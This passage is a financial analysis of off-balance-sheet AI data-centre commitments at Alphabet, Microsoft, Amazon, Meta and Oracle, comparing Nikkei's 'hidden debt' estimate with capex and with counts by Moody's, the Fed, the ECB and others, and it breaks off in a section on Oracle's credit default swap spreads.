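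Microsoft added $29.2 billion of leased assets in fiscal 2026, including $24.6 billion under finance leases, the kind that most resembles a purchase. Amazon added $22.8 billion in calendar 2025, according to the *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* in its annual report, but only $2.9 billion of this was under finance leases. Amazon's figure also covers warehouses, shops, aircraft and delivery vehicles, so data centres must account for a smaller part of it.

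The gap is wider for future buildings. Based on the $365 billion estimate, Microsoft's leases that had not yet started were more than twice Amazon's in September. Leases made up 59% of Microsoft's off-balance-sheet commitments in June but 39% of Amazon's in September, when Amazon had committed almost as much to buying property and equipment as to renting.

The two companies' borrowing fits this pattern. The face value of Microsoft's bonds fell from $49.2 billion to $46.1 billion in fiscal 2026, while its uncommenced leases more than tripled. Amazon raised more long-term debt in a single quarter than Microsoft had outstanding in bonds. Nikkei's measure counts future rent but not bonds, so a company that rents looks more indebted than one that borrows to build the same computing capacity.

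## Growth since 2022 compared with capital spending

Yamada wrote that hidden debt had swelled eightfold in four years. Leung checked this by adding up uncommenced leases and purchase commitments in the five companies' accounts for fiscal 2022, which came to $206.296 billion. The July total divided by that baseline gives

$1,650.676 billion ÷ $206.296 billion = 8.0015.

The multiple is therefore right for the categories Nikkei chose. The "four years" is less certain, and the growth may have taken less time.

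### How fast the commitments grew each year

Growing eightfold means doubling three times. Over four years that is one doubling every 16 months, or a yearly rate of

8.0015^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 68%.

But fiscal 2022 ended in May 2022 for Oracle, in June for Microsoft, and in December for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Nikkei's figures for the last three companies date from March 2026, only three and a quarter years later. Its figure for Microsoft's purchase commitments dates from June 2025, three years after Microsoft's fiscal 2022 ended. The average growth period, weighted by each part's share of the July total, is about 3.4 years.

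| Time taken to grow eightfold | Yearly growth | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years, as Nikkei reported | 68% | 16 months |
| 3.4 years, the weighted average | 84% | 14 months |
| 3.25 years, from December 2022 to March 2026 | 90% | 13 months |

Nikkei does not give its baseline. If it used accounts from early 2022 for some companies, 68% is about right. If it used the annual accounts, as Leung did, 84% is the better estimate.

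### Which companies account for the increase

The July total is $1,444 billion higher than the five companies' combined commitments in fiscal 2022. Splitting the increase exactly among the companies would require a 2022 figure for each, but only Oracle's is known even roughly, at no more than $9.1 billion. The other four therefore had at least $197 billion between them that year.

The table splits that $197 billion equally among the four companies, then shows how much the result would change if a company's share were as low as 10% or as high as 40%.

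| Company | Increase, with an equal split | Share of the increase | Share if its 2022 figure was higher or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $371 billion | 26% | 24% to 28% |
| Alphabet | $359 billion | 25% | 23% to 27% |
| Microsoft | $289 billion | 20% | 18% to 22% |
| Oracle | $264 billion | 18% | 18% to 19% |
| Amazon | $161 billion | 11% | 9% to 13% |

The missing 2022 figures for individual companies matter little because the combined 2022 total is only an eighth of the July total. Meta and Alphabet together account for about half of the increase under any reasonable split of the 2022 total. Oracle's share of the increase is much larger than its fiscal 2026 revenue of $67.4 billion would suggest, and it started with almost no commitments of this kind.

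### Most of the increase came after June 2025

Growth was uneven, so a steady annual rate of 68% or 84% describes it poorly. After the companies reported their June 2026 quarter, Bloomberg compared their commitments with those of a year earlier. According to 华尔街见闻's *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元*, a Chinese news report on Bloomberg's count, Alphabet's $902 billion was more than nine times its figure for the previous year, and Meta's nearly $700 billion was more than eight times.

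In June 2025, Alphabet had at most about $100 billion of commitments, Meta had at most about $88 billion, and Microsoft had $234.8 billion. Amazon probably had no more than the $181.1 billion it reported six months later. These add up to about $604 billion, compared with $1,377 billion for the same four companies in the July total. At least $770 billion, or roughly two-thirds of their increase since 2022, therefore came after June 2025. The share was probably higher, because Nikkei had no newer figure for Microsoft's purchases and so counted no growth in them after that date.

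A year-end total for all five companies is harder to calculate. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Moody's had counted $662 billion of uncommenced leases. Amazon had $84.8 billion of purchase commitments. Alphabet had $72.5 billion under its narrower measure, according to Morgan Stanley research cited in Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). Adding Microsoft's $142.1 billion from June 2025 brings the known total to $961 billion. This excludes Meta's and Oracle's purchase commitments and Alphabet's open orders, which together could have been about $340 billion.

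The five companies therefore ended 2025 with between $1.0 trillion and $1.3 trillion of commitments. To reach the July total, they must have added at least $350 billion in the first few months of 2026, about a quarter of the increase since 2022.

Leases give a cleaner series, because all five companies report them every quarter:

| Date of the filings | Uncommenced leases at the five companies | Source |
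|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $662 billion | Moody's, in Fortune |
| Mostly March 2026 | $821 billion | Leung |
| Mostly June 2026 | $1.1 trillion | Morgan Stanley, in Axios |
| Mostly September 2026 | $1,304 billion | Sean |

Leases almost doubled in nine months. Alphabet's purchase commitments grew much faster, from $72.5 billion at the end of 2025 to $707 billion in June 2026.

### The total in the latest filings

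By late November the companies' commitments had reached about $3.2 trillion, nearly twice the July total.

| Company | Uncommenced leases | Purchase and other commitments | Total | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $130.5 billion | $924.4 billion | $1,054.9 billion | September 2026 |
| Meta | $355.7 billion | $454.5 billion | $810.3 billion | September 2026 |
| Microsoft | about $365 billion | $228.6 billion | about $594 billion | Leases September, purchases June |
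| Amazon | $164.9 billion | $254.4 billion | $419.3 billion | September 2026 |
| Oracle | $288 billion | about $13 billion | about $301 billion | Leases August, purchases May |
| Total | $1,304 billion | about $1,875 billion | about $3,179 billion | |

Most of this total is firmly documented. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon account for $2.285 trillion. The leases of Microsoft and Oracle, which Sean includes in the five-company figure of $1.304 trillion, bring the sum to about $2.94 trillion. Microsoft's purchase commitments come from its June annual report. Oracle's $13 billion is an estimate for May, but it is too small to matter here.

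On its October earnings call, Alphabet put its "pre-commencement leases and other obligations" at $152 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), published on the technology site Platformonomics. That is about $21 billion more than the leases alone. Including the extra amount would raise the five-company total by less than 1%.

Taken at face value, $3,179 billion is 15 times the fiscal 2022 baseline, and the $1,529 billion added since the July total is more than the companies added in the four years before. Alphabet accounts for 42% of the latest increase, Meta for 26%, Microsoft for 17%, Amazon for 14% and Oracle for 2%.

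Some of the increase, however, comes from better or different counting. Amazon's $159.6 billion of agreements for property and equipment may have existed in March without appearing in the July total. Roughly $65 billion of Microsoft's increase probably came before March 2026, because Nikkei used an old figure for the company's purchases. Alphabet may also have switched from counting minimum amounts to counting maximum ones. If that switch explains all $95 billion of the summer rise in its multi-year purchase commitments, the three adjustments together remove about $320 billion, which still leaves an increase of about $1.2 trillion across the companies in roughly six months.

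The dates have the opposite effect. Microsoft's purchase commitments grew by $86.5 billion in the year to June, so another quarter at that pace would add about $22 billion. Oracle has signed contracts for almost none of the chips it plans to install.

### Capital spending from 2022 to 2026

Capital spending (capex) is what a company spends on long-lived assets in a given year. Most published totals cover Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta but leave out Oracle.

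| Year | Capex of the four companies | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about $155 billion | |
| 2023 | about $155 billion | none |
| 2024 | about $250 billion | +61% |
| 2025 | about $410 billion | +64% |
| 2026 | $720 billion to $740 billion (forecast) | about +78% |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from the companies' own results. In 2022 Amazon spent about $64 billion, Meta $32 billion, Alphabet $31 billion and Microsoft $28 billion. The Microsoft figure includes finance leases and combines its fiscal quarters to match the calendar year. The 2024 figure follows from Fitzgerald's calculation that the $210 billion the four companies spent in the third quarter of 2026 was 84% of their spending in all of 2024.

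The series is consistent with a separate *Financial Times* tally of $1.1 trillion from the start of 2023 to June 2026, cited in 金融界's *四大科技巨头AI资本开支突破万亿美元 今年计划投入7450亿美元* (2026). The table gives $815 billion for 2023 to 2025, and Fitzgerald's figures imply about $305 billion for the first half of 2026, for a total of about $1.12 trillion.

Published totals for 2025 differ by about $50 billion. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gives $359 billion, based on Bloomberg's calculations, while other reports give about $410 billion. The difference almost certainly comes from how Microsoft's spending is counted. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $295 billion in 2025. Microsoft paid $64.6 billion in cash for property and equipment in its fiscal year 2025, which ended that June, bringing the total to almost exactly $359 billion. If Microsoft's spending is instead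 counted over calendar year 2025 and includes finance leases, it rises to about $118 billion and the total to $413 billion.

Both totals are defensible, but only the higher one can be compared with the forecasts for 2026, because Microsoft's forecast covers the calendar year. Spending of $725 billion would be about twice the lower total of $359 billion and 77% above the higher total of $410 billion. The 77% rise would still be the fastest in the series.

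### The 2026 forecast, from $650 billion to $740 billion

The companies raised their spending plans twice during 2026, then trimmed them slightly.

| After results in | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | $200 billion | $175–185 billion | $115–135 billion | $140 billion or more (estimate) | about $650 billion |
| April | $200 billion | up to $190 billion | $125–145 billion | $190 billion | up to $725 billion |
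| July | $220 billion | $195–205 billion | $130–145 billion | $175 billion | $720–745 billion |
| October | $220 billion | $195–205 billion | $135–145 billion | $170 billion | $720–740 billion |

The first total comes from Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). Fitzgerald estimated Microsoft's spending because the company had not yet given a forecast for the calendar year. Microsoft gave one in April, and Bloomberg's *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026) added up the highest figure from each company.

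Part of the April increase would cover higher prices rather than more computing capacity. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that most of his company's increase was due to higher component costs, "particularly memory pricing". Higher prices must also account for some of the growth in purchase commitments, since the companies are ordering the same scarce components years ahead. Growth in the dollar figures for both capex and commitments therefore overstates the growth in physical capacity, though none of the companies says by how much.

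Amazon and Alphabet raised their forecasts again in July, and *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) gave the new total as $745 billion. A figure of about $760 billion has also circulated. Its origin is unclear, but adding Microsoft's April forecast of $190 billion to the highest July forecasts of the other three companies gives exactly $760 billion. Microsoft's July forecast was $15 billion lower. If the figure came from that sum, it mixes forecasts from two dates and was never the companies' combined forecast.

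Microsoft's July reduction may be partly due to accounting, because the company now assumes its data centres will last longer, which keeps more of its new leases out of capital spending.

October's results lowered the top of the range by another $5 billion. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its forecast because of delays in "third party capacity deliveries". When a landlord hands over a building late, Microsoft spends less that year, and the lease stays in the footnotes for longer. A fall in capex can therefore come with a higher off-balance-sheet total even if the company has signed nothing new.

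The four companies look likely to reach the forecast. They spent more than $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so they need to spend between $205 billion and $225 billion in the fourth quarter, compared with $210 billion in the third. Meta needs the largest increase, from $35 billion in the third quarter to between $49 billion and $59 billion in the fourth. Alphabet needs to go from $51 billion to between $63 billion and $73 billion. For 2027, Alphabet expects a significant increase and Amazon plans to spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion between them.

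Adding Oracle brings the 2026 forecast to roughly $800 billion. Oracle spent $55.7 billion in the year to May 2026 and expects to spend $90 billion to $95 billion in the following year, which suggests about $75 billion for the calendar year. The market research firm TrendForce reached a similar total in August. Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) reports that TrendForce expected nine American and Chinese companies to spend more than $886.7 billion, nearly 90% of it by these five. By October TrendForce had raised its forecast for the nine to $957 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

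### The same four companies on both sides

Nikkei's eightfold growth figure is not fully comparable with the capital spending forecast, because it includes Oracle and the forecast does not. Without Oracle, the July total is $1,377 billion and the 2022 baseline is between $197 billion and $206 billion, so the other four companies' commitments had grown about sevenfold.

| Four companies, without Oracle | 2022 | July total | Latest filings |
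|---|---|---|---|
| Off-balance-sheet commitments | about $200 billion | $1,377 billion | about $2,880 billion |
| Capex in the same year | about $155 billion | up to $725 billion (April forecast) | about $730 billion (October forecast) |
| Commitments as a multiple of yearly capex | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.9 |

Up to the July total, commitments had grown sevenfold and capital spending was on course to grow almost fivefold, a smaller gap than Nikkei's headline might suggest. A reader could reasonably have concluded that these companies were just building much more and signing contracts to match.

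That explanation does not fully account for the later filings. In six months the four companies' commitments roughly doubled, while their capex forecast hardly changed. The commitments equaled nearly four years of capex at the 2026 rate, compared with little more than one year's worth in 2022. They also exceeded the total the four companies have ever spent on capex, which Fitzgerald puts at about $2 trillion.

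Longer contracts explain much of the change. Alphabet now reserves suppliers' capacity into the early 2030s, and the companies are leasing buildings that will not open for years. Outside lenders also help commitments grow faster than capex. Morgan Stanley's analysts, quoted by Axios, say suppliers and developers can borrow against a large technology company's promise to pay, "allowing capacity to be built before the hyperscalers make any payments". (Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest cloud data centres.) When a developer borrows this way, it pays the builders, and the tenant reports no capex during construction.

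### Why commitments and capex cannot be added together

Adding the $3.2 trillion of commitments to the $730 billion of capex, for a total of almost $4 trillion going into AI, would count a good deal of the money twice.

Commitments are measured on a single day, while capex is measured over a year. Suppose a company signs a contract on 1 January for $100 billion of servers, with a quarter of them to arrive in each of the next four years. By 31 December it has received and paid for $25 billion of servers, which it reports as capex, and its commitments have fallen from $100 billion to $75 billion. Adding the opening commitments to the year's capex would give $125 billion, although the company will pay only $100 billion in all.

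In general,

closing commitments = opening commitments + new contracts − deliveries − cancellations.

A rise in the total therefore understates how much a company has signed. Alphabet's purchase commitments grew by $113 billion between June and September, and it spent $51 billion on capex in the same quarter. If all of that spending had come from existing commitments and Alphabet had not changed its counting method, it would have signed about $165 billion of new contracts. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly right, so this is only a rough estimate.

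How much of next year's capex is already in the commitments varies a great deal between the companies:

| Company | Purchase commitments due in about a year | Period | Capex forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $213 billion | 12 months from September 2026 | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $199 billion | Year to June 2027 | $170 billion |
| Meta | $121 billion | 2027 | $135–145 billion |
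| Amazon | $64 billion (property and equipment only) | 2027 | $220 billion |

Alphabet and Microsoft have already signed commitments about equal to their annual capital spending, or larger. Not all of this will become capital spending, because Alphabet will resell some of the hardware and both companies' figures include energy or other running costs. Meta's figure includes cloud capacity, which it will report as an operating expense. Still, all three would find it hard to cut spending quickly in 2027. Amazon appears to have more freedom because it spends the most of the four but has committed to much less of its equipment in advance.

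With leases, the overlap depends on accounting choices. Take the 15-year lease at $1 billion a year discussed earlier, which has a present value of $9.7 billion at a 6% discount rate:

| How the tenant treats the lease | Capex in the first year | Capex over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Finance lease, counted in full when it begins, as at Microsoft | $9.7 billion | $9.7 billion |
| Finance lease, counted as the tenant repays principal, as at Meta | about $0.4 billion | $9.7 billion |
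| Operating lease | nothing | nothing |

The tenant's off-balance-sheet commitment before handover is $15 billion in every case. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) notes that Meta's capex includes principal payments on finance leases and Amazon's forecast is for "cash" capex, so the combined $720 billion to $740 billion mixes several definitions. Much of the $1.3 trillion in leases that have not yet started may never appear in a capex forecast, because capex excludes operating leases and the interest part of rent.

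Joint ventures also make it harder to separate capital spending from off-balance-sheet commitments. Fitzgerald reports that Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Meta will contribute about $8 billion, and its partners and their lenders will provide the other $33 billion. None of that $33 billion is Meta's capex, although Meta will lease both sites once they open.

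## Counts by Moody's, central banks and investment analysts

In 2026 a rating agency, a newspaper, an investment bank and two central banks also added up large technology companies' off-balance-sheet commitments. Their totals rose from $662 billion in February to more than $4 trillion in November. Most of the increase comes from newer filings, longer lists of companies and broader categories, and none of the counts contradicts Nikkei's.

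### Moody's count of leases

The rating agency Moody's counted only leases, at the same five companies as Nikkei. Moody's (2026), in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*, found that the companies had promised $969 billion of future rent by the end of 2025. Of this, $307 billion was for leases that had begun and $662 billion was for uncommenced leases, those that had not. Uncommenced leases had nearly tripled from $231 billion a year earlier.

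Moody's compared the $662 billion of uncommenced leases with the companies' adjusted debt, its own measure, which includes ordinary borrowings and leases that have begun. The uncommenced leases equalled 113% of adjusted debt, which was therefore about $586 billion. Adjusted debt will rise by less than 113% when these leases begin. According to an endnote, the $662 billion is undiscounted, and Moody's will add only the discounted amount. If every lease were like the 15-year one discounted earlier at 6%, adjusted debt would rise by about $428 billion, or 73%.

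David Gonzales, one of the report's two analysts, did not think the companies had been evasive. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center*, that the leases were "yet to be on the balance sheet" because the companies had not yet received what they were paying for. The greater concern in his report was that leasing reduces flexibility, because a tenant cannot sell a data centre or borrow against it in a bad year, as an owner can.

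### How rent and guarantees can both go unrecorded

The same report also criticised the accounting for payments that neither the $662 billion nor the July total includes. US data-centre leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, but some AI tenants now sign for a much shorter first term, with options to renew. Chips and other key equipment last only four to six years, so a tenant that renews must also decide whether to fill the building with new hardware. Tenants often give landlords a residual value guarantee to reassure them, as Meta did for Hyperion.

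US accounting rules test the renewal rent and the guarantee separately. A tenant counts the rent for a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a likelihood above 70%. The tenant records a payment under the guarantee only if that payment is "probable", and a payment can fall due only if the lease ends. A tenant that is likely but not reasonably certain to renew can therefore leave out both the rent and the guarantee payment.

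Suppose a tenant signs for four years at $1 billion a year, with an option on four more, and guarantees the building's value. It sees a 60% chance that it will renew. If it leaves, there is an even chance that it will owe the landlord $4 billion. Then

expected further payment = 60% × $4 billion + 40% × 50% × $4 billion = $3.2 billion.

The tenant would disclose the first four years of rent as a commitment and record none of the $3.2 billion as a liability. Most of that sum is rent for four more years in the building, but the tenant would get nothing in return for a payment under the guarantee.

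Companies generally have to record guarantees at fair value from the start, but Moody's explains that this rule does not cover a residual value guarantee within a company's own lease. Alphabet therefore recorded $815 million in June for backing $43.8 billion of other companies' rent, while Meta has recorded nothing for its $28 billion guarantee. The difference is small for now, since a guarantee on an unfinished building may be worth close to nothing, but it could matter more in the 2030s. Moody's wants companies to tell investors when the expected payout changes, even if payment is not yet probable, because a rising figure would be an early warning.

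The rating agencies disagree about how to treat Meta's guarantee. Gonzales told the capital-markets magazine IFR that the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction" (*Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals*, 2026). Moody's has said it may add to a company's debt if it expects a renewal or a payout that the accounts leave out. S&P, which the Hyperion venture hired to analyse its credit, adds nothing for the guarantee because an outside appraisal valued the campus well above the guaranteed amount, but it said it might change its view. The appraisal may not hold in a slump, which is when Meta would be most likely to leave.

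### "Shadow borrowing"

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation that serves central banks, did not publish a total. In March its economists Egemen Eren, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov, named in Bloomberg Government's *AI Hyperscalers' Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026), described "shadow borrowing". In the BIS study, the term means obligations "economically akin to debt" that lie largely outside corporate balance sheets. The economists had in mind special-purpose vehicles like the one at Hyperion.

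This is narrower than Nikkei's "hidden debt". It covers Meta's lease at Hyperion, because a lender has already advanced money that Meta's rent will help repay. It excludes ordinary server orders, which are part of the July total.

The BIS economists named several ways in which trouble could spread:

- A vehicle may need to replace its loans before the rent has paid them off. If lenders have become cautious by then, it will have to pay more or may not find the money.
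- Private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system and the public bond market, tend to lend freely in good times and pull back in bad ones. Vehicles that depend on them could lose access to money when they most need it.
- A fall in a data centre's value could trigger a guarantee, which would pass the loss back to the technology company.

Insurers and private credit funds hold much of the debt, and banks provide the vehicles with credit lines, so a problem at one data centre could affect all of them. The study doesn't estimate how likely this is. In January, BIS's *Financing the AI boom* (2026) judged that risks to financial stability "appear moderate", provided AI companies meet high earnings expectations. The five companies' commitments have more than doubled since then. By October, *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) was reporting that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet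 arrangements paid for a growing share of AI infrastructure.

### Two counts of $3 trillion in August

In August the *Wall Street Journal* found about $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments, mostly related to AI, in the footnotes of nine technology companies' latest filings. According to an extract in MBI Deep Dives, that was about three times what the nine owed on existing leases and long-term borrowings.

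Morgan Stanley reached a similar total the same month for seven companies, Nikkei's five plus the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom. Axios reports that the bank found $1.1 trillion of uncommenced leases at the five and $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments at all seven. The headline figure is their sum, $2.8 trillion, rounded up. The seven companies had an estimated $770 billion of debt and leases on their balance sheets.

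Morgan Stanley used Alphabet's narrower figure for purchase commitments, $707.0 billion. With the wider figure, $811.0 billion, Morgan Stanley's total would have been about $2.9 trillion. Axios also cautions that companies could in theory renegotiate some of these contracts, and that the total doesn't show when the money is due.

The two counts differ more on leases. The *Journal* found $904 billion, about $200 billion less than Morgan Stanley, even though it looked at more companies. It may have used older filings for some of them, and Microsoft's uncommenced leases alone grew by $132.5 billion between its March and June reports. To reach $3 trillion, the *Journal* must also have counted about $2.1 trillion of purchases and other contracts, about $400 billion more than Morgan Stanley. Its two extra companies and broader figure for Alphabet could explain much of that difference.

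### How much of the $904 billion would become a liability

The *Journal* illustrated its article with an iceberg, with recorded obligations above the water and off-balance-sheet commitments below. Olga Usvyatsky, who writes a Substack newsletter, pointed out that the two parts used different measures. Companies record existing leases at present value, but the *Journal* showed uncommenced leases at the full sum of future payments.

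She found that the recorded value of existing leases was about 20% below the payments due on them. Applying the same discount to the uncommenced leases gives

$904 billion × 0.80 ≈ $723 billion,

or $181 billion less than the iceberg implied. Usvyatsky offered this as an illustration and not as a forecast.

MBI Deep Dives quotes her calculation and agrees with the point, but argues that the discount is too small. Many existing leases have just a few years left, so discounting reduces the value of their payments only slightly. Many of the new data-centre leases will start in 2028 or 2029 and run for 15 to 20 years. At a rate of 6%, a 20% discount corresponds to level rent over about seven years, which supports this objection.

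| Assumption about the new leases | Share recorded at commencement | Liability |
|---|---|---|
| Same discount as existing leases (Usvyatsky) | 80% | $723 billion |
| Same discount as Microsoft's existing finance leases | 74% | $669 billion |
| All run for 15 years, discounted at 6% | 65% | $585 billion |
| All run for 20 years, discounted at 6% | 57% | $518 billion |

Usvyatsky's $723 billion is therefore probably near the top of the range. All four figures give the value of each lease on the day it begins. For a lease that starts three years from now, discounting back to today at 6% would reduce that value by another 16%.

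Discounting makes less difference to purchase commitments, because many of them come due within a few years. Discounting everything would still leave the *Journal*'s $3 trillion figure well over $2 trillion.

### The Federal Reserve's count

The US Federal Reserve added a section called "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout" to its *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November. None of the five previous editions had such a section, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Fed looked at the same seven companies as Morgan Stanley, using figures up to the June quarter. It counted more than $1 trillion of uncommenced leases and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees.

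The Fed warned that these amounts are undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt on the balance sheet. In a speech three days later, Fed governor Michael Barr called the $3 trillion a "potential maximum nominal value". He expected the seven companies' recorded debt to pass $800 billion before the end of the year. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that it had done so by June.

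The Fed did not publish a breakdown by company. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion, compared with about $3.07 trillion on its reading of the Fed's chart:

| Type of commitment | Amount in the reconstruction | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommenced leases | $1.14 trillion | 36% |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | 61% |
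| Guarantees, at their maximum | $115 billion | 4% |

"Potential maximum" is a slightly misleading description of the total. It suits the guarantees, which cost nothing unless a tenant fails or a building loses value, but these are only about 4% of the total. Most of the rest is rent and order payments that the seven companies expect to make in the normal course of business, as long as landlords and suppliers deliver.

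But guarantees are growing quickly. On 17 August Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion at an Ohio campus that the developer SB Energy is building. Nvidia would have to pay if a tenant became insolvent or failed to pay its bills. The guarantee takes effect as the leases begin and shrinks over 20 years. Cape Fear Advisors left it out of the reconstruction because Nvidia signed it after June. Including it would raise the guarantees to $220 billion, or about 7% of the total.

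Some of the commitments also concern the same buildings. The reconstruction includes both Meta's rent at Hyperion and its guarantee of the campus's value, and Meta could owe money under both.

### Who holds the risk

The Fed focused more on the connections behind the total than on its size. A large technology company with strong credit signs a lease, and a developer with weaker credit borrows against it. EconoTimes reports that makers of graphics processing units similarly guarantee the future value of chips that their customers use as collateral. In both cases, the stronger company helps the weaker one borrow while barely changing its own balance sheet.

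High-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (investment funds that lend to businesses) and other private lenders hold the riskier part of the resulting debt. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure, but this is not a measure of risky lending because it includes the big technology companies and utilities as well as developers, special-purpose vehicles and private credit funds.

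If demand for AI computing fell, these investors would not bear all the losses. The Fed wrote that the largest technology companies "may absorb losses in the event of a future downturn" (quoted by Cape Fear Advisors), and that their exposure may be much larger than their recorded liabilities. Barr worried that when "it is hard to know where risk resides" (quoted by Lichtenberg), a loss in one place could make investors sell elsewhere too.

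The Fed also estimated that borrowers had more than $1.1 trillion of public debt outstanding for advanced computing. Adding this to the $3 trillion would count some money twice, because developers will repay some of the debt from rent that the Fed has already counted.

The economist Jason Furman thinks an AI bust would probably not turn into a crisis like that of 2008. In *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (2026), he points out that business development companies have about one dollar of debt for each dollar of equity, so such a fund could lose half its assets before its lenders lost anything. Before 2008, firms that held risky mortgage assets were leveraged 30 to 40 times, so a fall of about 3% in the value of their assets could wipe out their equity. They also relied on overnight loans that lenders could withdraw at once.

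Furman accepts that investors in AI could lose a great deal and that the risks are growing. He argues that the losses would be less likely to spread, which is compatible with the Fed's account of who would suffer them. The Fed also described the banking system as sound and resilient. But the one-to-one figure covers only business development companies, one of the groups on the Fed's list, so it doesn't show how well the others would cope.

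### The European Central Bank's $4 trillion

Five days after the Fed's report, the European Central Bank (ECB) published a higher estimate of off-balance-sheet commitments, more than $4 trillion in the June quarter, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The ECB's total covers the same seven companies as the Fed's, plus Anthropic.

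If the seven had about $3.2 trillion in commitments, as the reconstruction from their filings suggests, the ECB's total is at least $800 billion higher. Some of the difference must be Anthropic's, and the ECB may also have used wider categories. Including Anthropic creates an overlap, because it has promised to pay Google for computing capacity and Google has promised to pay suppliers for the chips that will provide it. Both promises are real, but adding them together overstates how much money will go into building data centres. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing is making it hard to judge the underlying demand for AI.

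In the ECB's bad scenario, AI earnings disappoint while the companies gradually bring the full debt from the build-out onto their balance sheets. Lichtenberg likens this to December 2007, when Citigroup moved $49 billion of assets from its off-balance-sheet vehicles onto its own books to prevent rating downgrades and forced sales. But Citigroup was responding to a crisis, whereas technology companies will record their leases at handover even if business is excellent, though poor earnings would make those liabilities harder to bear.

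### Why the later totals exceed Nikkei's

| Count and month of publication | Companies | Date of the figures | What it includes | Total | Discounted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's, February | Nikkei's five | End of 2025 | Uncommenced leases | $662 billion | No |
| Nikkei, July | Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | Mostly March 2026 | Uncommenced leases and purchase commitments | $1.65 trillion | No |
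| *Wall Street Journal*, August, in MBI Deep Dives | Nine | Latest filings in August | Off-balance-sheet commitments, including $904 billion of leases | About $3 trillion | No |
| Morgan Stanley, August, in Axios | Nikkei's five, Nvidia, Broadcom | Mostly June 2026 | Uncommenced leases and purchase commitments | About $3 trillion | Apparently not |
| Federal Reserve, November, in Lichtenberg | Nikkei's five, Nvidia, Broadcom | June 2026 | Uncommenced leases, take-or-pay contracts, guarantees | More than $3 trillion | No |
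| ECB, November, in Lichtenberg | Nikkei's five, Nvidia, Broadcom, Anthropic | June 2026 | All off-balance-sheet commitments | More than $4 trillion | Not stated |

These counts rely largely on the same companies' filings, so they are not independent evidence. Their rough agreement makes an error in Nikkei's addition unlikely, but it cannot show how much of the committed money the companies will eventually pay.

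The reconstruction of the Fed's total makes it possible to say roughly where the extra $1.5 trillion came from:

| Step from the July total to the reconstruction | Amount |
|---|---|
| The July total | $1.65 trillion |
| Newer filings from the same five companies | $0.8–1.0 trillion |
| Nvidia's supply and capacity contracts | $0.28 trillion |
| Guarantees | $0.12 trillion |
| Broadcom's commitments and other differences | $0.1–0.3 trillion |
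| Total in the reconstruction | $3.18 trillion |

The second row is a range because Amazon's June total is between the $210 billion it had in March, on Nikkei's measure, and the $419 billion it reported in September. It also uses Alphabet's narrower figure for purchases, as Cape Fear Advisors did. Between half and two-thirds of the gap therefore comes from one more quarter of filings and, for Microsoft, a full year's growth in purchase commitments. If Nikkei had applied the same method to the June filings, it would have reported about $2.5 trillion to $2.7 trillion for its five companies.

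## Evidence on whether the companies can pay

Credit prices, ratings, contracted revenue and cash flow are better evidence of how easily the companies can pay than the total of their signed contracts, which shows only how much they have promised. By these measures, Oracle is in a much weaker position than the other four, although S&P expects all five to spend more cash than their operations bring in this year and next.

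### The price of insuring Oracle's debt

A credit default swap (CDS) is insurance against a borrower failing to pay its debts. The buyer pays a yearly fee, called the spread, and the seller makes up the loss if the borrower defaults. Traders quote the spread in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point of the debt insured. At 200 basis points, insuring $10 million of bonds costs $200,000 a year.

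In August, Michael Lebowitz wrote for Real Investment Advice that Oracle's five-year spread had jumped from below 50 basis points to roughly 200, while spreads at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had stayed relatively flat. He concluded that the worry about big technology companies' credit was overwhelmingly about Oracle, and that Nikkei's study complicated this view but did not change it.

Oracle's spread has almost doubled again since then. It stood at 371 basis points at the start of December, nearly twice its level in the 2008 financial crisis, according to CFi.CN's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026). On 4 December it reached a record 384.87, according to *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, BriefTea's summary of a Reuters article.

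A spread implies a rough chance of default. If lenders would recover 40% of their money, a common assumption, then

yearly chance of default ≈ spread ÷ (1 − 0.40).

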